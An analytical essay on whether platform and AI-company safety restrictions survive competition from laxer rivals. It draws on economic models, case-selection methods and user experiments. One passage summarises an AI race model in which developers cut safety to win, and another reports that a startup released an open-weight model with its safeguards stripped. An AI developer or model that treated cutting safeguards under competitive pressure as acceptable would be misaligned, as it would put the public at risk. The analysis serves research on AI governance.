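# Do platform safety restrictions survive competition? The historical evidence

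## The question and how each case is judged

Online platforms limit what people may do on them. Social networks remove threats, search engines reject some advertisements, app stores reject some apps, and AI services decline some requests. Many of these limits are voluntary, so companies can drop them. The limits also cost money. Companies have to pay reviewers, and users whose posts are removed or whose questions go unanswered may leave for a less strict competitor.

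In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, critics of self-regulation, predicted that AI companies would easily discard their own safety policies once these became inconvenient, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Social networks, search engines, app stores and payment companies faced permissive rivals before AI companies did, so their history can be used to test this prediction. The question is how often these platforms relaxed their restrictions after a competitor gained ground, and what was different where they kept them.

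### Restrictions, loosening and pressure

A *safety restriction* is a rule, default setting, refusal or access limit that a platform adopts to reduce harm, whether or not a law requires it. A classified-ads site's ban on fireworks listings would be one example. The term covers much more than deleting posts. The EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, also counts demotion (making an item less visible), demonetisation (cutting off the income from it) and account suspension as content moderation. AI developers write many of their restrictions into acceptable use policies, binding terms that list what users may not do with a model. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 distinct prohibited uses across the policies of 30 developers. Developers also have model behaviour policies, which govern what the model itself will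 do, such as which requests it refuses.

*Loosening* is a change that permits more than before. The ads site can loosen the written rule by deleting the ban on fireworks, loosen enforcement by keeping the ban but no longer checking listings, or grant an exemption so that only licensed dealers may list fireworks. Loosened enforcement is the hardest to detect from outside. Klyman found that AI developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. Comparing old and new policy texts can therefore miss a real change.

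*Competitive pressure* is an actual or feared loss of users, customers or contracts to a rival. The ads site is under competitive pressure when dealers start moving to a site that accepts fireworks, or when its managers expect them to. An *open alternative* is a substitute that no single company can restrict, such as an app that people install from outside the official store.

Keeping a restriction is not always better than loosening it. According to Klyman, strict enforcement of AI use policies can shut out researchers and block beneficial uses, and some developers use these policies to keep competitors away from their models. A rule meant to keep out competitors may survive for decades while protecting only the company. Even a well-designed rule does little if the people it restrains have all moved to a laxer site.

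### When a permissive rival is a threat

A rival with looser rules may not win users, because many platforms have *network effects*, meaning the service becomes more useful to each person as more people join. A fireworks dealer, for example, gains little from a permissive site that has no buyers. Network effects protect a large platform and its rules until many people start to leave. Each departure then gives the remaining users less reason to stay.

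*Using several services at once*, which economists call multi-homing, weakens the protection. In 2025 about 225 million people in the United States used Instagram each month and more than 170 million used TikTok. The country has at most about 300 million people older than 13, so at least 95 million must have used both. Someone with both apps can try the rival without giving up the first, so a platform can lose a lot of its users' time to a rival while its user count stays the same.

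*Open-weight models* are AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that on August 31, 2026, the startup Abliteration released a version of GLM-5.3 that lacked many of the model's usual safeguards. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai had published the original open-weight model earlier that month. Developers do attach conditions to open weights. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample, 12 released the weights of their main models, and all 30 had use restrictions of some kind. But a licence only gives the developer a legal claim against someone who breaks it, and does not stop the model from running.

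### Why timing alone does not show cause

Suppose the ads site starts allowing fireworks a year after a permissive rival becomes popular. Competition may have forced the change, but at least five other explanations fit the same order of events, and each case needs checking against all of them.

After a change of owner or political climate, the people in charge of a site may want different rules, out of conviction or to please a government. This explanation is more likely if many rules change within weeks of a takeover or an election, especially if some of them were no stricter than the rival's. A company that is cutting costs tends to dismiss reviewers and leave the text of the rule unchanged.

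The company may have found the rule excessive because it blocked a lot of harmless material. Evidence for this would include complaints, error counts or successful appeals from before the change. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) describes a reversal that may be an example. A change in law is easier to check, because companies subject to that law should change their rules at about the same time and companies elsewhere should not. Pressure from a large customer is another possible explanation, and an exemption that fits one customer's needs is a reason to suspect it.

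These explanations can also be true together. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a guide to studying causes within single cases, distinguishes explanations that exclude each other from "coincident" ones, which contribute to the outcome independently. Evidence for one coincident explanation does not count against another. For example, a new owner may dislike the fireworks ban and also be losing dealers. A customer's threat to take a contract to a rival is itself competitive pressure, so in that case the two explanations are the same.

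When there are enough companies, comparing them can separate the causes. Economists do this with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much a group changed after an event affected it, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar group that the event did not affect. ITIF's *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025) explains the method using the short TikTok outage in the United States.

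Here is how that would work for platform rules, with invented numbers. In an ordinary year, one platform in ten loosens a given kind of rule. Then a permissive rival enters some markets, and over the next year six in ten of the platforms that face it loosen the rule, as do five in ten of those that do not. The shares rose by 50 and 40 percentage points, so the rival accounts for at most 10 points, and even that assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed alike. Real events seldom allow so clean a comparison, because there are few large platforms and most of them face the same rivals, so much depends on the evidence inside each case.

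### Documented links and timing links

A *documented link* is evidence that the company named a rival as a reason for the change, either publicly or in internal records. An internal example would be a manager at the ads site writing to colleagues that dealers were leaving and the ban had to go. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a public example when he told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Model Republic). A *timing link* is a change that followed a rival's rise, with no record that the rival was the reason.

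Giving a documented link more weight than a timing link has a basis in political science. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence by what it can establish. Finding "smoking-gun" evidence confirms an explanation, while not finding it only weakens the explanation somewhat. "Straw-in-the-wind" evidence makes an explanation worth considering but can neither confirm it nor rule it out. A documented link works roughly like smoking-gun evidence, and a timing link like straw-in-the-wind evidence. A missing memo therefore does not rule out competition as a cause, and many business decisions leave no documents that outsiders ever see.

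Collier also describes a "hoop" test, which an explanation must pass to remain under consideration. Competition passes this test only if the rival's gain, or at least the fear of it, came before the decision to loosen. If the ads site decided to allow fireworks before anyone there had heard of the rival, competition did not cause the decision. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same evidence can count for more or less depending on what the researcher already knows.

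That warning matters for documented links, which vary in quality. A company may blame a competitor for a decision it made to save money, or cite principle for one it made because it was losing users. Because public statements are made for an audience, a memo that circulated among colleagues before the decision deserves more trust than an interview given after it.

### The record for each case

Comparing cases requires the same facts about each one. The table lists six facts to record and fills them in for the invented ads site.

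| Entry | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The date it took effect | March 2019: ban on fireworks listings |
| Rival's gain | Its date and size, in users, time spent or revenue | During 2021 a site that allows fireworks grows from 2 to 5 million monthly users |
| Change | Its date and form: written rule, enforcement or exemption | September 2022: exemption for licensed dealers |
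| Reason given | The company's own explanation, public or internal | "Requests from sellers" |
| Other explanations | Any of the five that apply | New owner in June 2022 |
| Outcome | Kept, loosened, tightened or replaced | Loosened |

On these facts, timing links the ads site's change to the rival, but the new owner, who arrived three months before the change, is a serious competing explanation. An internal memo from May 2022 proposing the exemption and naming the rival would document the link and show that the proposal predated the owner. A case is judged "replaced" when a company swaps one restriction for another against the same harm, such as a ban for an age check. Journalists can easily mistake this for a reversal.

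The dates are often the hardest part to establish. For recent years, the EU's Digital Services Act helps. The text published by the Council of the EU requires online platforms to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, and to submit their moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database. For older changes, researchers mostly rely on the Wayback Machine, an archive of saved web pages. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) used it to follow 67,545 rules in 5,225 Reddit communities. The study required at least one saved page every six months, so for some communities the date of a change is uncertain by months. If the rival rose within such a gap, the hoop test can't be used because we don't know which came first.

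Other platforms left fewer records. *Federating Governance* (2026) looked for old rules on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. Only 10 of 100 popular servers had any saved page from before October 2022, and the study could compare just 60 servers across all three of its dates. Among the romantic AI services that *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) examined, only Grok kept earlier versions of its terms public.

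### Why reported cases mislead

The press is more likely to report that a company dropped a rule than that it kept one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index criticised the companies but also listed each one's progress, including Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits. Axios' coverage of the index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), led with the weakened commitments.

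This habit of attention produces *selection bias*, which occurs when the outcome of a case affects whether anyone hears of it. Suppose, in another invented example, that companies drop 30 of 100 restrictions and keep 70, and the press reports 27 of the dropped ones and 7 of the kept ones. A reader who collects all 34 reported cases will find that 27 of them, or 79%, are reversals, although the true rate is 30%. Each report is accurate, so the error comes entirely from the press covering 90% of reversals and only 10% of survivals. Even if reversals were only three times as likely as survivals to be reported, they would make up 56% of reported cases.

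Researchers have been able to measure a distortion of this kind in medicine because drug companies must register their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using them to seek approval. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* traced 105 trials of antidepressants, of which the FDA judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others, and ten of those 25 appeared as positive because the articles left out unfavourable results or changed which result counted as the main one. The journals therefore showed 62 successes in 77 trials, or 81%, when the FDA had judged only 50% of all the trials positive. Registration and other reforms seem to have helped. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues,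 2022) found that open reporting of negative trials rose from 11% for older drugs to 47% for newer ones, though the newer group had only 15 such trials. Platform restrictions have no comparable register, so nobody knows how far to correct the count of news stories.

Selecting cases by outcome also makes it harder to identify causes. Suppose 24 of the 30 dropped restrictions (80%) had faced a permissive rival, but so had 56 of the 70 surviving ones (also 80%). The rival then made no difference, but someone who studied only the dropped restrictions couldn't discover this. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

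Case histories of platform rules therefore have to look for survivors deliberately, especially restrictions that lasted while a laxer rival was growing. Ten cases drawn at random from the 34 reported cases above would include only about two survivors. Seawright and Gerring (2008) also argue, in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, that random selection is risky for very small samples because a handful of random cases can easily be unrepresentative. However, the share of survivors among hand-picked cases depends on how they were picked, so it cannot be used to estimate how often restrictions last. That estimate needs a complete list fixed in advance, such as all the companies that signed a particular pledge.

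## What economic models predict

Economists usually model a platform as a company that sets its rules to earn as much money as possible. Real owners have other motives too, but the simplification lets economists work out when a lax rival gives a company a reason to loosen a restriction. The answer varies between models, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what users want.

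### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform with strict rules has 100 million users and earns $10 a year from each. With lax rules it would have 110 million users but earn $8 from each, because advertisers would pay less to appear beside the extra material those rules allow. If a lax rival then entered the market, the platform would keep 85 million users under strict rules and 108 million under lax ones.

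| Situation | Strict rules | Lax rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100m × $10 = $1,000m | 110m × $8 = $880m |
| Lax rival enters | 85m × $10 = $850m | 108m × $8 = $864m |
| Lax rival, and advertisers pay less beside unsafe content | 85m × $10 = $850m | 108m × $7 = $756m |

The platform earns $120 million more with strict rules than with lax ones before the rival arrives and $14 million less afterwards, so a company that cared only about profit would then loosen its rules. But if advertisers pay so little to appear beside unsafe content that the platform earns only $7 per user, strict rules are again more profitable, by $94 million. The two policies are equally profitable at about $7.87 per user.

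Small changes in these numbers can reverse the result. At $8 per user under lax rules, strict rules would still bring in more money if they kept 87 million users instead of 85 million. The table also leaves out the cost of enforcement. In the last row, strict rules would lose their lead if they cost over $94 million a year more to enforce than lax ones. Outsiders rarely know such figures well enough to predict what a company will do.

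The reason people join a rival matters more than the rival's size, because its growth puts pressure on a rule only to the extent that a looser rule would have kept people from leaving. In the example, the rival takes 15 million users from a strict platform but only 2 million from a lax one. Suppose instead that the rival had grown because it had better videos, and would take 15 million users either way. The platform would then earn $850 million with strict rules and $760 million with lax ones (95 million users at $8), so it would have no reason to loosen its rules.

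### Advertising and subscription revenue

A platform may have reasons to be strict or lax even when it has no rival. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, modelled a single platform whose users differ in how extreme their posts are. More extreme users get more out of posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform picks a cut-off and removes posts more extreme than that. It loses the users whose posts it removes, but moderate people who had stayed away may now join.

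The result depends on the basic value of reading, *v*, and the value of posting, α, which the model multiplies by the user's extremeness. With *v* = 0.32 and α = 0.5, about 72% of potential users join a free platform that has no moderation. If the platform removes everything above 0.8 on the extremeness scale, the remaining 80% all join. A platform that earns a fixed amount of advertising money per user therefore moderates, but a subscription platform does not, because its fee has already put off the most moderate people and those who remain are less bothered by extreme posts.

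If posting matters less, say α = 0.2, both kinds of platform moderate, and the subscription platform is much stricter. The best cut-off is √(2*v*) = 0.8 under advertising and √(2*v*/3), or about 0.46, under subscription. In general, advertising platforms are more likely to moderate, but subscription platforms are stricter when they do, so the strictest and the laxest platforms should both be subscription services.

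Liu and colleagues compared this with real policies. They started from a marketing website's list of 103 social media platforms and kept 67, dropping messaging apps, services without English-language policies, and those whose policy or main source of income they could not establish. At least five paid online workers read each policy and answered whether the platform removed any content, and then whether it removed each of nine kinds, such as nudity, hate speech and spam.

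Only two of the 67 platforms removed nothing, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the other 65, the policies of ad-funded platforms covered slightly fewer kinds of content, as the model predicts. The gap was about 0.75 of a category when Liu and colleagues counted each category that at least half the workers found in the policy. When they averaged the workers' answers instead, the gap shrank to about 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant. These results support the model only weakly. Two platforms are too few to establish a pattern, and a platform can ban many categories of content but barely enforce the bans.

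The model does give a reason to expect weak enforcement. When moderation technology makes mistakes, some extreme users stay because they hope to escape removal, so a platform that sells advertising can end up with more users than it would have with perfect technology. In *Moderating Content-Hosting Platforms*, Ng and Taylor (2025) found that a profit-seeking platform may also choose limited moderation even when moderation costs nothing, because moderation makes honest creators easier to believe and they then put less effort into their posts. Lax rules alone are therefore not evidence of competitive pressure.

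### Advertisers and users with different tastes

Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, model a platform where users decide whether to join and advertisers decide whether to buy space. Some of the content is "unsafe", meaning that it is not clearly illegal but could embarrass a brand. The platform sets the price of an ad and the share of unsafe content it removes. Removing more reassures advertisers, but it also changes the size of the audience they pay to reach, because users may like or dislike unsafe content. In the model, a platform without rivals does not moderate at all if users like unsafe content a lot and advertisers lose little by appearing beside it.

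Madio and Quinn then added a second, identical platform. Each user joins one of the two, while advertisers can buy space on both. Competition becomes fiercer as users find it easier to switch. Fiercer competition reduces moderation if φ is greater than −λγ/2 and increases it if φ is smaller, where φ is users' taste for unsafe content (negative if they dislike it), λ is advertisers' loss from that content, and γ is users' dislike of ads.

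With λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, for example, the dividing line is φ = −0.1. Users who enjoy unsafe content (φ above zero) get less moderation as competition grows. So do users who dislike it only slightly (φ = −0.05), because a safer platform attracts more advertisers and the extra ads annoy them. Only users who dislike it more strongly (φ = −0.2, for instance) get more moderation. If ads did not bother users at all, the dividing line would be zero.

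The same model therefore produces a *race to the bottom*, in which companies loosen their rules to win users from each other, and a *race to the top*, in which they win users by being stricter. An earlier draft, *User-generated content, strategic moderation, and advertising* (Madio and Quinn, 2020), found only the race to the bottom, concluding that moderation falls as competition intensifies, whatever moderation costs. That draft assumed that users on average dislike moderation, which makes the result unsurprising. The published version drops the assumption, and moderation can then rise or fall. Its introduction still describes lax moderation as the usual effect of fiercer competition, a stronger claim than the formal result supports.

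Anyone who uses this model to argue that competition erodes a particular rule therefore has to show that users want the banned material, or at least do not mind it much. Sometimes they do want it. Tumblr, for example, lost nearly 30% of its traffic after it banned pornography in late 2018, as Madio and Quinn note. But few people would leave a platform because it removed too much spam.

Advertisers are also a less reliable defence of safety rules than the worked example suggests. In the published model, if moderation is expensive, the platform moderates more as advertisers' fears rise, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it moderates less and lowers its prices for advertisers. When advertisers are very nervous but users hardly care, the platform can also remove more content than is best for everyone overall.

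### When a popular platform can stay strict

Madio and Quinn's model has two identical platforms, but a popular platform facing a newcomer has an advantage because its users' friends are already there. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (Sasaki and Langbort, 2024) calculates how strict such a platform can be before a news source moves to a rival without rules and takes followers along. The source wants people to believe a certain claim whether or not it is true, and the popular platform limits how often it may lie. The source can accept the limit and keep its whole audience, or move and lie more to only those who follow it. Users decide whether to follow by weighing the source's news against the friends they would leave behind.

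In the simulations, the claim is true 20% of the time, so a source that is always honest persuades the people it reaches 20% of the time. Users keep believing a source as long as it lies in no more than about 58% of the cases where the claim is false. A source that lies this often persuades people 67% of the time. The source can therefore gain from moving only if it keeps more than 30% of its audience (0.2 divided by 0.67). It would also have to lie less than the maximum to bring people along, because at 58% its news is worth nothing to them.

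Under some conditions, the popular platform can ban lying altogether without losing anyone. It helps if the platform offers better ways to keep up with friends than the rival does, and if its communities are tight-knit, since a person with many friends on the platform gives up more by leaving. If news spreads widely, the source of the news has more reason to comply, because it depends on distant users who are unlikely to follow it to the rival. If news does not travel far, the source cares mostly about the people close to it, and the platform's position is weaker if those people are sympathisers who are quick to believe surprising claims.

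Sasaki and Langbort also argue that several lax rivals would threaten a popular platform less than a single one would, because users who left would scatter and find few of their friends on any one rival. This argument depends on network effects, so it would not apply to a chatbot that is just as useful to someone whose friends all use a different one.

The model assumes that users choose one platform and that no other news source can replace the one that leaves. Sasaki and Langbort point out that if people can use both platforms, the popular one need not lose any users when the source leaves, so it can enforce any rule. But people have limited time, and if those who prefer the other platform spend all of it there, the popular platform keeps little more than their accounts. Sasaki and Langbort left advertisers out of the model because advertisers who want moderation would only make strict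 rules easier to keep.

### How one departure leads to others

Users also react to each other's posts, so removing a small group can change who else wants to stay. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) models this by placing each user's posts at a point on a line, such as the political spectrum. Each user likes posts within a certain range and leaves if too few of the posts they see fall inside it. A platform's rule is the range of posts it allows. Without a rule, a single user whose posts nobody else likes may keep everyone else away, so a strict platform can be much larger than a lax one.

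Once there is a rival, the outcome depends on who tolerates whom. In one example, a platform bans 5% of its users so that another 10%, who cannot stand them, will stay. A new platform without rules takes in the banned users. A second group likes everything that the banned users post but only part of what is on the old platform, so it follows them. A third group then follows the second. The old platform started with 95% of all users and ends with the 10% it was trying to keep. (The percentages come from setting the example's one free number, ε, to 0.1.)

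The company could have kept the other 90% by having no rule and accepting the loss of the 10%. A company that foresees this may loosen its rules before it loses any users, and its user numbers would then show no sign of competitive pressure.

Dwork and colleagues also constructed the opposite case, in which most users are in the middle of the line and stay on a platform only if nearly everyone else there is like them. None of them wants to be the first to move to an empty platform, so the old platform can ban people on the left, the right or both without losing the users in the middle.

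A newcomer can even win users with a weaker product. Dwork and colleagues proved that, for some populations, a new platform with worse personalisation (the ability to show people what they like) can choose a rule that attracts a large share of an established platform's users. Their example is a forum about a sports league. Good personalisation attracts people who care about only one team, and their posts crowd out everything else, so the general fans leave. With worse personalisation, the single-team fans never join and the general fans stay. The proof shows that such populations exist, but not how common they are.

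### Races between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that each want to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system does not cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1, and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if it does not mind who wins and 1 if losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

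If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to 60%.

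The race is usually closer when there are more teams. If each team's capability is set at random between 0 and 1, the leader is ahead by one third on average with two teams and by one sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

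Safety stays above zero in this model because a disaster would harm the winner along with everyone else. If the harm fell only on outsiders, the winner would gain nothing from being careful.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated AI safety as a collective action problem, in which each company may prefer that all of them are careful but still be unwilling to be careful alone. AI developers now make similar arguments in their safety policies. Two more invented outcomes for the platform in the worked example can illustrate the problem. If the rival also adopted strict rules, the platform would keep 98 million users at $10 each. If the platform loosened its rules while the rival stayed strict, it would have 120 million users at $8 each.

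| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Platform is strict | $980m | $850m |
| Platform is lax | $960m | $864m |

The platform does best by matching its rival. If it has to decide without knowing the rival's choice, strict rules are the better choice as long as it thinks the rival is at least 41% likely to be strict. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which raises the probability that the platform assigns to a strict rival. The other four would change the current amounts in the table: a larger gain when both are strict (now $980 million), a smaller loss from being the only strict one (now $850 million), a smaller reward for exploiting a strict rival (now $960 million), and a worse result when neither is strict (now $864 million).

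Trust is not always enough to preserve the rule. If the platform could earn $1 billion by loosening while the rival stayed strict, it would do better to loosen no matter what the rival did. Something outside the market, such as a law that binds both companies, would then have to keep the rule in place.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

Most of these models assume that each person uses only one platform, although many people use several. Researchers who test the models only by counting users may therefore miss the competitive pressure.

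The models also treat moderation as a single setting, although real platforms have dozens of separate rules and can loosen one while tightening another. Platforms can also keep ads away from unsafe content without removing it. According to the Madio and Quinn draft, YouTube began in 2017 to allow ads only on content it considered suitable for advertisers, and Facebook announced a "brand safety" tool for advertisers in November 2019. In the worked example, a tool like this could raise the platform's income from $7 per user back to $8 while every unsafe post stayed up, which would make loosening moderation profitable again.

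The social media models apply poorly to chatbots. In those models, moderation attracts users because it reduces how much they see of what other people post, but chatbot users do not normally see other people's conversations. A refusal may protect the user or a third party, but it does little to make the service more pleasant for other customers. Business customers who fear embarrassment may still pay for a cautious chatbot, much as advertisers do.

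A different weakness of the race model is that it assumes one race with one winner. AI developers have sold one model after another, and none of those models has ended the competition. A company that expects to stay in business has more to lose from an accident, and it can later punish a rival that cuts corners on safety. This makes cooperation easier, provided that companies can see what their rivals are doing.

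Open alternatives do not fit well into any of the models, because once weights can be downloaded there is no one to negotiate a shared rule with. Platform owners also do not always maximise profit. Dwork and colleagues found that even owners who prefer some opinions to others may have to allow posts they dislike in order to keep the users they want.

### Predictions to check against the cases

Restrictions should last longer when the people who pay for the service want them. On ad-funded platforms, rules against material that embarrasses brands should therefore outlast other rules, unless the platform can keep ads away from that material. Subscription services should differ more from one another, with some very strict and others very lax. The prediction about ad-funded platforms would be wrong if they dropped their brand-sensitive rules as readily as any others.

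When users can easily switch platforms, competition should weaken rules against material they want and strengthen rules against material they strongly dislike. After a lax rival grows, a platform might relax its limits on nudity and become stricter about spam. If it relaxed both, cost-cutting or a new owner would be a more likely explanation than competition for users.

A rule should last longer when rivals have to follow it too, whether it is imposed by law or by a gatekeeper, a company that others depend on to reach their customers, such as an app store. When one company is exempted from a shared rule, the others should soon ask for the same treatment. Open alternatives could still undermine a shared rule.

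Finally, the models predict that restrictions protecting paying customers will outlast those protecting outsiders. A bank that buys an AI service will insist on safeguards against leaks of its data. But the people who appear in fake sexual images usually pay the image generator nothing, and its customers may want the images. In these models, a company has little reason to keep restrictions that protect outsiders when a rival has looser ones, unless courts, regulators or business partners penalize it for the harm.

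## Experiments on users, advertisers and competition

In the worked example, a platform lost 15 million users because of its strict rules once a lax rival arrived. Real companies rarely publish such a figure, so researchers have tried to estimate it from outside, by changing what some users see or by following people after a platform or a government tightened a rule. These studies measure how users react, but to learn how companies react to a new rival, researchers have mostly had to look at other industries.

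### Hiding toxic posts from volunteers

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at American adults. The recruitment material did not mention toxicity. Participants installed a browser extension that only recorded their activity for the first two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants. An algorithm estimated the share of human readers who would call a text toxic, which roughly means rude enough to make someone leave the discussion. The extension hid every text that scored above 30%, which was about 7% of what the platforms served.

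Compared with the control group, the treated users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads:

| Platform | Time per day | Ads per day |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.3 minutes less (9%) | 2.3 fewer (27%) |
| Twitter | 0.4 minutes less (could be chance) | 0.6 fewer (6%, weak evidence) |
| YouTube | 0.6 minutes less (7%) | Not measured |

Together that is about 2.3 minutes out of an average of 47, or 5%. Over the same weeks, the treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, and the increase came from rival social media such as Reddit. Most of the lost time may therefore have gone to competitors, a loss that a count of accounts would probably have missed.

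Users did not necessarily enjoy the content that kept them on the platform. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Yet there were signs that participants wanted more money to read further hateful posts than to read similar neutral ones. Swearing made no such difference. This complicates Madio and Quinn's model, which depends on users' taste for unsafe content. Users may spend time on posts they dislike, and a company that judges their taste by time spent will then wrongly conclude that they like those posts.

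The experiment covered only text on desktop computers, and the overall fall in engagement is statistically weaker when the margin of error is calculated more cautiously. More importantly, everyone else still saw the hidden posts, and the people who wrote them weren't punished, so the experiment tested a cleaner feed for a few people, not a platform-wide rule. A real rule might also change how people write. The treated users' own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, though the extension didn't alter what they wrote. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026 and still concluded that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and keeping users engaged.

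An experiment on the social network Bluesky had a more encouraging result. According to Northwestern University (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed promoted the posts that would get the most engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and its users enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is consistent with the browser experiment, since people can use a service less and enjoy it just as much.

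*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment that also changed what users saw, had results consistent with those of the browser study. Treated users shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they looked at fewer posts of any kind. But changing a recommendation algorithm can also make its recommendations worse, so some of the drop in viewing may be unrelated to toxicity.

### Protecting the people under attack

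An insult may make bystanders curious, but it gives its target a reason to leave. *The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) reports two field experiments on Twitter that bear on this difference. The public registration, *Content Moderation and Online Behavior* (2021), describes a plan to draw a daily sample of users who had posted hate speech and report a random half of them to Twitter. The reports made Twitter more likely to remove the posts but did not change how active the users were or how likely they were to post hate speech again.

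ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) reports that, in a subsample of hateful replies, reporting the replies increased the time that the attacked users spent on Twitter by 13 minutes a week, or 13%. The users who posted the hateful content stayed as active as before, so Twitter seems to have gained user time overall by enforcing its own rule.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a restriction's effect on platform use depends on what it covers. A rule against attacks on individuals keeps the targets on the platform and, in this case, did not drive away the attackers. A broad rule against rudeness also removes arguments that bystanders would have stopped to read, and there are many more bystanders than targets. A platform under competitive pressure should therefore find it easier to keep the narrow rule. The Twitter result may not hold for harsher penalties,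 because a report only raises the chance that a post disappears, whereas a ban removes the author.

### Laws and bans

Researchers can also use a *natural experiment*, a real event that changes conditions for some people and not others. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts soon after a complaint or risk heavy fines. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz studied the law's effects in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022). In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán summarise the study's finding that the law reduced hate online and offline without harming public debate.

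This is good evidence that compulsory moderation can work, but weak evidence about competition. The law applied to the big networks at the same time, so none had to be strict while its main rivals stayed lax.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two communities that Reddit had banned, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the laxer independent websites where they regrouped. Both communities had fewer active users, attracted fewer newcomers and produced fewer posts than they had on Reddit. But the former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation after the move.

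The same lead author reached a less reassuring conclusion about Parler, a lightly moderated network that went offline for several weeks in early 2021 after other companies stopped providing it with services. *Deplatforming Did Not Decrease Parler Users' Activity on Fringe Social Media* (2023) used a difference-in-differences comparison of 996 people and found that losing Parler did not reduce its active users' total activity on fringe networks. They became about 11 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe network on a given day on a desktop computer, and about 16 points more likely on a phone.

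One plausible reason for the contrast is that Reddit's banned communities had to rebuild on their own sites, while Parler's users could go to existing networks such as Gab and Rumble. That would fit the models' prediction that people hesitate to move to an empty platform. Neither study shows that strict rules push ordinary users away, because in both cases the users moved after somebody else closed the place where they gathered. The Reddit study does suggest that a mainstream platform can expel a troublesome group without creating an equally large rival. The studies do not settle whether the remaining users then follow the expelled group, as in the chain of departures that Dwork and colleagues modelled.

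### What advertisers say and what they pay

A cleaner platform that shows fewer ads can still earn as much by charging more for each. In the browser experiment, Facebook would have had to raise its prices by about 37% to make up for showing 27% fewer ads. Facebook charged roughly $6.72 for a thousand ad views in 2022, so showing 2.3 fewer ads a day would lose it about 65 cents per user over six weeks. That is a small sum per person, but it would be a serious loss over millions of users.

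Nobody knows whether advertisers would pay 37% more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no causal evidence on how much advertisers' demand depends on toxicity, so they looked at ad prices on Twitter, now X. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, many advertisers said they were worried about their brands. The average price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, a drop of 61%, but rose to $2.23 by 2024, more than before the sale. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as a hint that advertisers react only weakly to toxicity. They also cite research showing that advertisers are often unaware of misinformation near their ads, and so cannot punish the platform for it.

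The price series is a poor measure of a boycott, though. Spending is price multiplied by the number of ads sold, so a platform's average price can recover even after it loses many advertisers, if it sells fewer ads. Prices also move with the wider advertising market. A better test would compare individual companies' spending on X before and after the sale with their spending elsewhere.

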